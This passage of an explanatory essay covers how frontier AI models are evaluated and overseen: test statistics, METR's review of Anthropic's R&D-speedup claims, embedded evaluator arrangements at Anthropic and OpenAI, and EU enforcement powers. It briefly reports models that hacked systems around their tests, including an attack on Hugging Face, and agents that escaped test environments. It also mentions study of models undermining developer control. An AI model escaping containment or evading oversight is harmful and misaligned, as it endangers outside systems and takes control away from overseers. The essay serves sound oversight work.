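A success would change an onlooker's views much more than a failure. If she began with equal confidence in the two forecasters, a success would raise her confidence in the enthusiast to 97 percent (0.60 ÷ 0.62). A failure would raise her confidence in the skeptic only to 71 percent (0.98 ÷ 1.38), because the enthusiast had also thought failure quite likely. Testers with limited money should choose tasks on which the two groups strongly disagree, because a result can do little to settle their dispute when their forecasts are nearly the same.

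Researchers have already recorded some useful predictions about AI. In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers discussed what it would mean if models solved the engineering tests of the time, and most predicted that AI research would speed up significantly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) grew out of a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI could automate its own development. The report sets out the assumptions behind their disagreement and the evidence that might resolve it. But both documents cover a whole field, so their predictions are harder to score than a probability for the result of one planned test.

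### How many runs does a rare discovery need?

Even a well-designed evaluation can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model finds a particular route to its goal in 2 percent of runs, the chance that it finds the route at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Ten runs would reveal the route 18 percent of the time, and 100 runs would reveal it 87 percent of the time:

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a 2 percent route | Chance of seeing a 0.5 percent route |
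|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 | 64 percent | 22 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent | 39 percent |
| 150 | 95 percent | 53 percent |

The Navy could not have repeated a Fleet Problem this often. Even if all 21 Fleet Problems had tested the same thing, an event with a 2 percent chance of occurring in each would have had only about a one-in-three chance of occurring at least once.

These figures assume that somebody notices the route. If the people or programs reading the logs recognize it only half the time, the chance of discovering it in 100 runs is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A model given the same instructions every time may keep making the same poor first choice, so testers should vary the instructions and starting conditions.

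### Cost, danger and false alarms

The app test cost about $1,000 and Anthropic's compiler about $20,000, so running them 100 times would cost about $100,000 and $2 million. But about $975 of the app test's cost went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, so testers could run the agent 100 times, stopping just before submission, for no more than about $2,500 in model costs. They could then pay for a full run only when a shortened one produced something interesting. The cost of free play is harder to reduce, because a two-week game with ten people takes about 800 hours of skilled work.

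Realistic tests can also harm people outside them. The attack on Hugging Face had limited immediate consequences, but Booth points out that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The models had hacked the systems around the test, so testers should assume that a capable model will attack the barriers as well as the target. They can test the barriers with weaker models first and monitor every run. For the most dangerous abilities, they may have to use a harmless substitute, as the Navy did with practice torpedoes, even though the substitute could hide a failure or an unexpected success.

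More runs also produce more false alarms. If 1 percent of runs produce something that only looks like a discovery, 100 runs have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testers should therefore try to reproduce any discovery in new runs before they announce it, preferably with help from independent assessors. If a method usually fails but one success could do serious harm, testers should still warn people about it and give its success rate.

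Good scores can also cause a false alarm if people expect them to carry over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff actually do. None of them, including the two that lead the institute's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

Open-ended tests are also poor at ranking models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that results can vary more between runs of one model than between different models. Testers often change the rules as well. Epoch AI banned a card partway through its Earthborne Rangers tests and did not rerun most of the older models. It is reasonably confident that the ban would not have affected their scores but warns that old and new results may not be directly comparable.

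Testers can keep one set of tasks fixed to track trends and freely change a second set to look for surprises. The Navy never had a fixed set, because each Fleet Problem had a new scenario and the umpires' rules kept changing. When an AI model does something unexpected in the second set, testers can write a repeatable test for that behavior, add the test to the fixed set, and run older models on it to find out whether the behavior is new.

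## Who should judge the results, and what makes a finding count?

The company that trains an AI model usually also writes the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. After a bad result, it may have to delay a product or pay for stricter security while its competitors carry on. This incentive can affect the findings even if nobody cheats, because employees interpreting an ambiguous result know which interpretation would cost the company less.

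The interwar Navy judged its own exercises too. But its aviators, submariners and battleship officers competed for the same budget and argued over the results in front of one another at the critique. Employees of an AI company may disagree just as strongly, but outsiders seldom hear them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

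Anthropic's risk reports cover how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, among other dangers. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was so small. If one researcher in ten had noticed a model doing something alarming, there would be a 19 percent chance that none of the 16 respondents had (0.9¹⁶).

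In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company added that it was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

METR also read a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

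METR therefore found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best estimate, but it was a poor early warning. A reader who saw "not yet" would probably have assumed that the threshold was still far away, while the people who wrote the sentence thought they might already have crossed it.

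### How fast was Anthropic really going?

METR published its own estimate on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was a 1.9-fold speedup in Anthropic's capability index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested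 that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in speed, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's headline figure in November, "about twice as fast", covered all causes, while Anthropic's statement in August, "not yet by a factor of 2", covered only the effect of AI, so the first does not by itself disprove the second. A threshold has to specify whether it measures the effect of AI or the total acceleration.

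It also has to specify how sure anyone must be. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of progress from all causes, and its measurements are about as uncertain as METR's. If it must act only when it is 95 percent sure it has crossed the threshold, it can wait until its estimate reaches about 2.6. If it must act unless it is 95 percent sure it hasn't, it has to start at about 1.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 would therefore trigger safeguards only under the second rule. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a miss would probably do more harm than a false alarm.

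Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and include a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

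Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the evidence. If the evidence revealed how to speed up AI research, publishing it would spread the danger METR had come to assess. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both unsure how to read it, so another expert might have read it differently. Anthropic could address this without publishing the evidence by having a second outside team study it and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's.

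### What the outside evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving METR closer access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess.

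A good evaluation takes more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

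| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will study | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
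| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

Transluce, a nonprofit, has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work with a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December, including at least one model that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI had to approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing.

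The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms for anyone hoping to learn of a new ability early, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. If Transluce found something alarming in such a model, the public would not hear of it from Transluce. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is outside the research team but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

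*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what they may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring program was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

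A rule like this keeps rumors and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' most candid remarks. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

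Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

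### Outsiders who depend on an invitation

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company months before release. Much of the risk also depends on things a test of the model cannot measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

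METR's work so far is the strongest evidence that outsiders help. It told readers that the February report was weak and that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had the same evidence and had written down their doubts, but the public did not learn of those doubts in August.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that the arrangement at Anthropic is far too weak. Gyges points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away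 METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator who needs a company's permission to return next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's reviews in May and November suggest that this has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic, but we can't tell from them whether it would have written something different if it didn't depend on the company for access.

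Gyges is right about authority, but his standard for social distance would be hard to meet without losing expertise. The people who know how an evaluation of a leading model can go wrong have mostly worked at these companies or with people who do. Someone without those ties might have stopped when Mythos Preview first declined to work on AES. Insiders also know which results surprised them and which experiments they abandoned, and an outsider may not think to ask about either.

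Employees and outsiders could do different jobs. Employees are better placed to get the most out of a model and explain strange results, while outsiders are better placed to decide whether the evidence meets a threshold, because they don't have to pay for the safeguards. For this to work, the company would have to record its observations before anyone argues about what they mean. In the fleet exercises, an umpire's note that planes had reached a fleet stayed useful even when his ruling on the damage did not.

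### Acting on what a company expects

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The filing came shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The company meets the threshold if it either observes a large enough speedup or expects one. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not because of what it had observed from current ones.

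A rule based on expectations gives people time to prepare. Suppose AI now makes a company's research 1.7 times as fast, and this figure grows by 3 percent a month. The figure will pass two in about five and a half months. If the safeguards take six months to build, the company has to start now, before anyone can observe a doubling. If the rule required an observed doubling before work began, the safeguards would arrive late.

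However, nobody can check an expectation when a company announces it, so a company that dislikes the consequences of a threshold can say it expects slower progress. Anthropic's wording also let it accept the threshold without conceding METR's point that its July models might already have crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model only technically crosses a threshold and seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not quite reached the threshold. He still wants developers to honor their thresholds as written, because otherwise nobody can rely on the commitment.

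A company could publish its expectations as numbers so that outsiders can check them. For example, it might give a 60 percent chance that the speedup will exceed twofold by June and state how it will measure the speedup. One forecast would be too little evidence to judge by, but after a dozen, outsiders could see whether the company's expectations tend to be too low. A threshold for the observed speedup should also stay in force, to catch an increase the forecasters missed.

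### Two accounts of Google DeepMind's progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress. Its evidence, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), was that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

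But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's top executives, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

Both statements could be true, though the company may also play down AI's role when writing about risk and play it up when talking about its products. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and without AI the company's index would have slowed from 14 points a year to 10. If AI kept it at 14, the index would show no acceleration, even though AI was making progress 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The company may also have changed its mind, or gained more from AI, in the weeks between the two statements.

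The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. Even if AI made coding instant, a researcher who spends half her time coding could at most double her output, because her other work would take as long as before. If AI made her coding eight times as fast, her output would rise by a factor of only 1.8. According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of an article by Kwa, faster coding lets a team try more product ideas, but the team may find good ones only about as often as before. The amount of code could therefore grow much faster than progress.

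A controlled trial would be better evidence than an interview or a steady index because, unlike them, it could separate the effect of AI from the effects of more computing and more staff. For two months, the company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its newest model or to teams using one from a year earlier. If the time that similar projects take typically varies by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, the trial would need about 35 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup. The trial would slow down half the teams, which is probably a good reason for a company in a race to avoid it. It would also miss gains that spread across the whole company, such as better shared software.

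Before starting, Google DeepMind could say what result would change its mind. If it wrote down that a speedup above 1.5 would count as significant, it could not later describe 1.6 as routine to one audience and a breakthrough to another.

### The European Commission's powers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote much of the agreements, but the European Commission does not need a company's invitation to evaluate its models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that, since August 2, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

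The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Commission's powers may not cover the testing in which those incidents began. The Next Web (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the law exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that Europeans can buy, but not the experiments in which its developer first discovered what the model could do. Evaluators invited by a company can see some of those experiments, but their access depends on the company's goodwill.

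The Commission also needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and few people can. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, while also assessing Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. Its experience in the companies probably improves its advice, but if METR has a blind spot, the regulator could share it.
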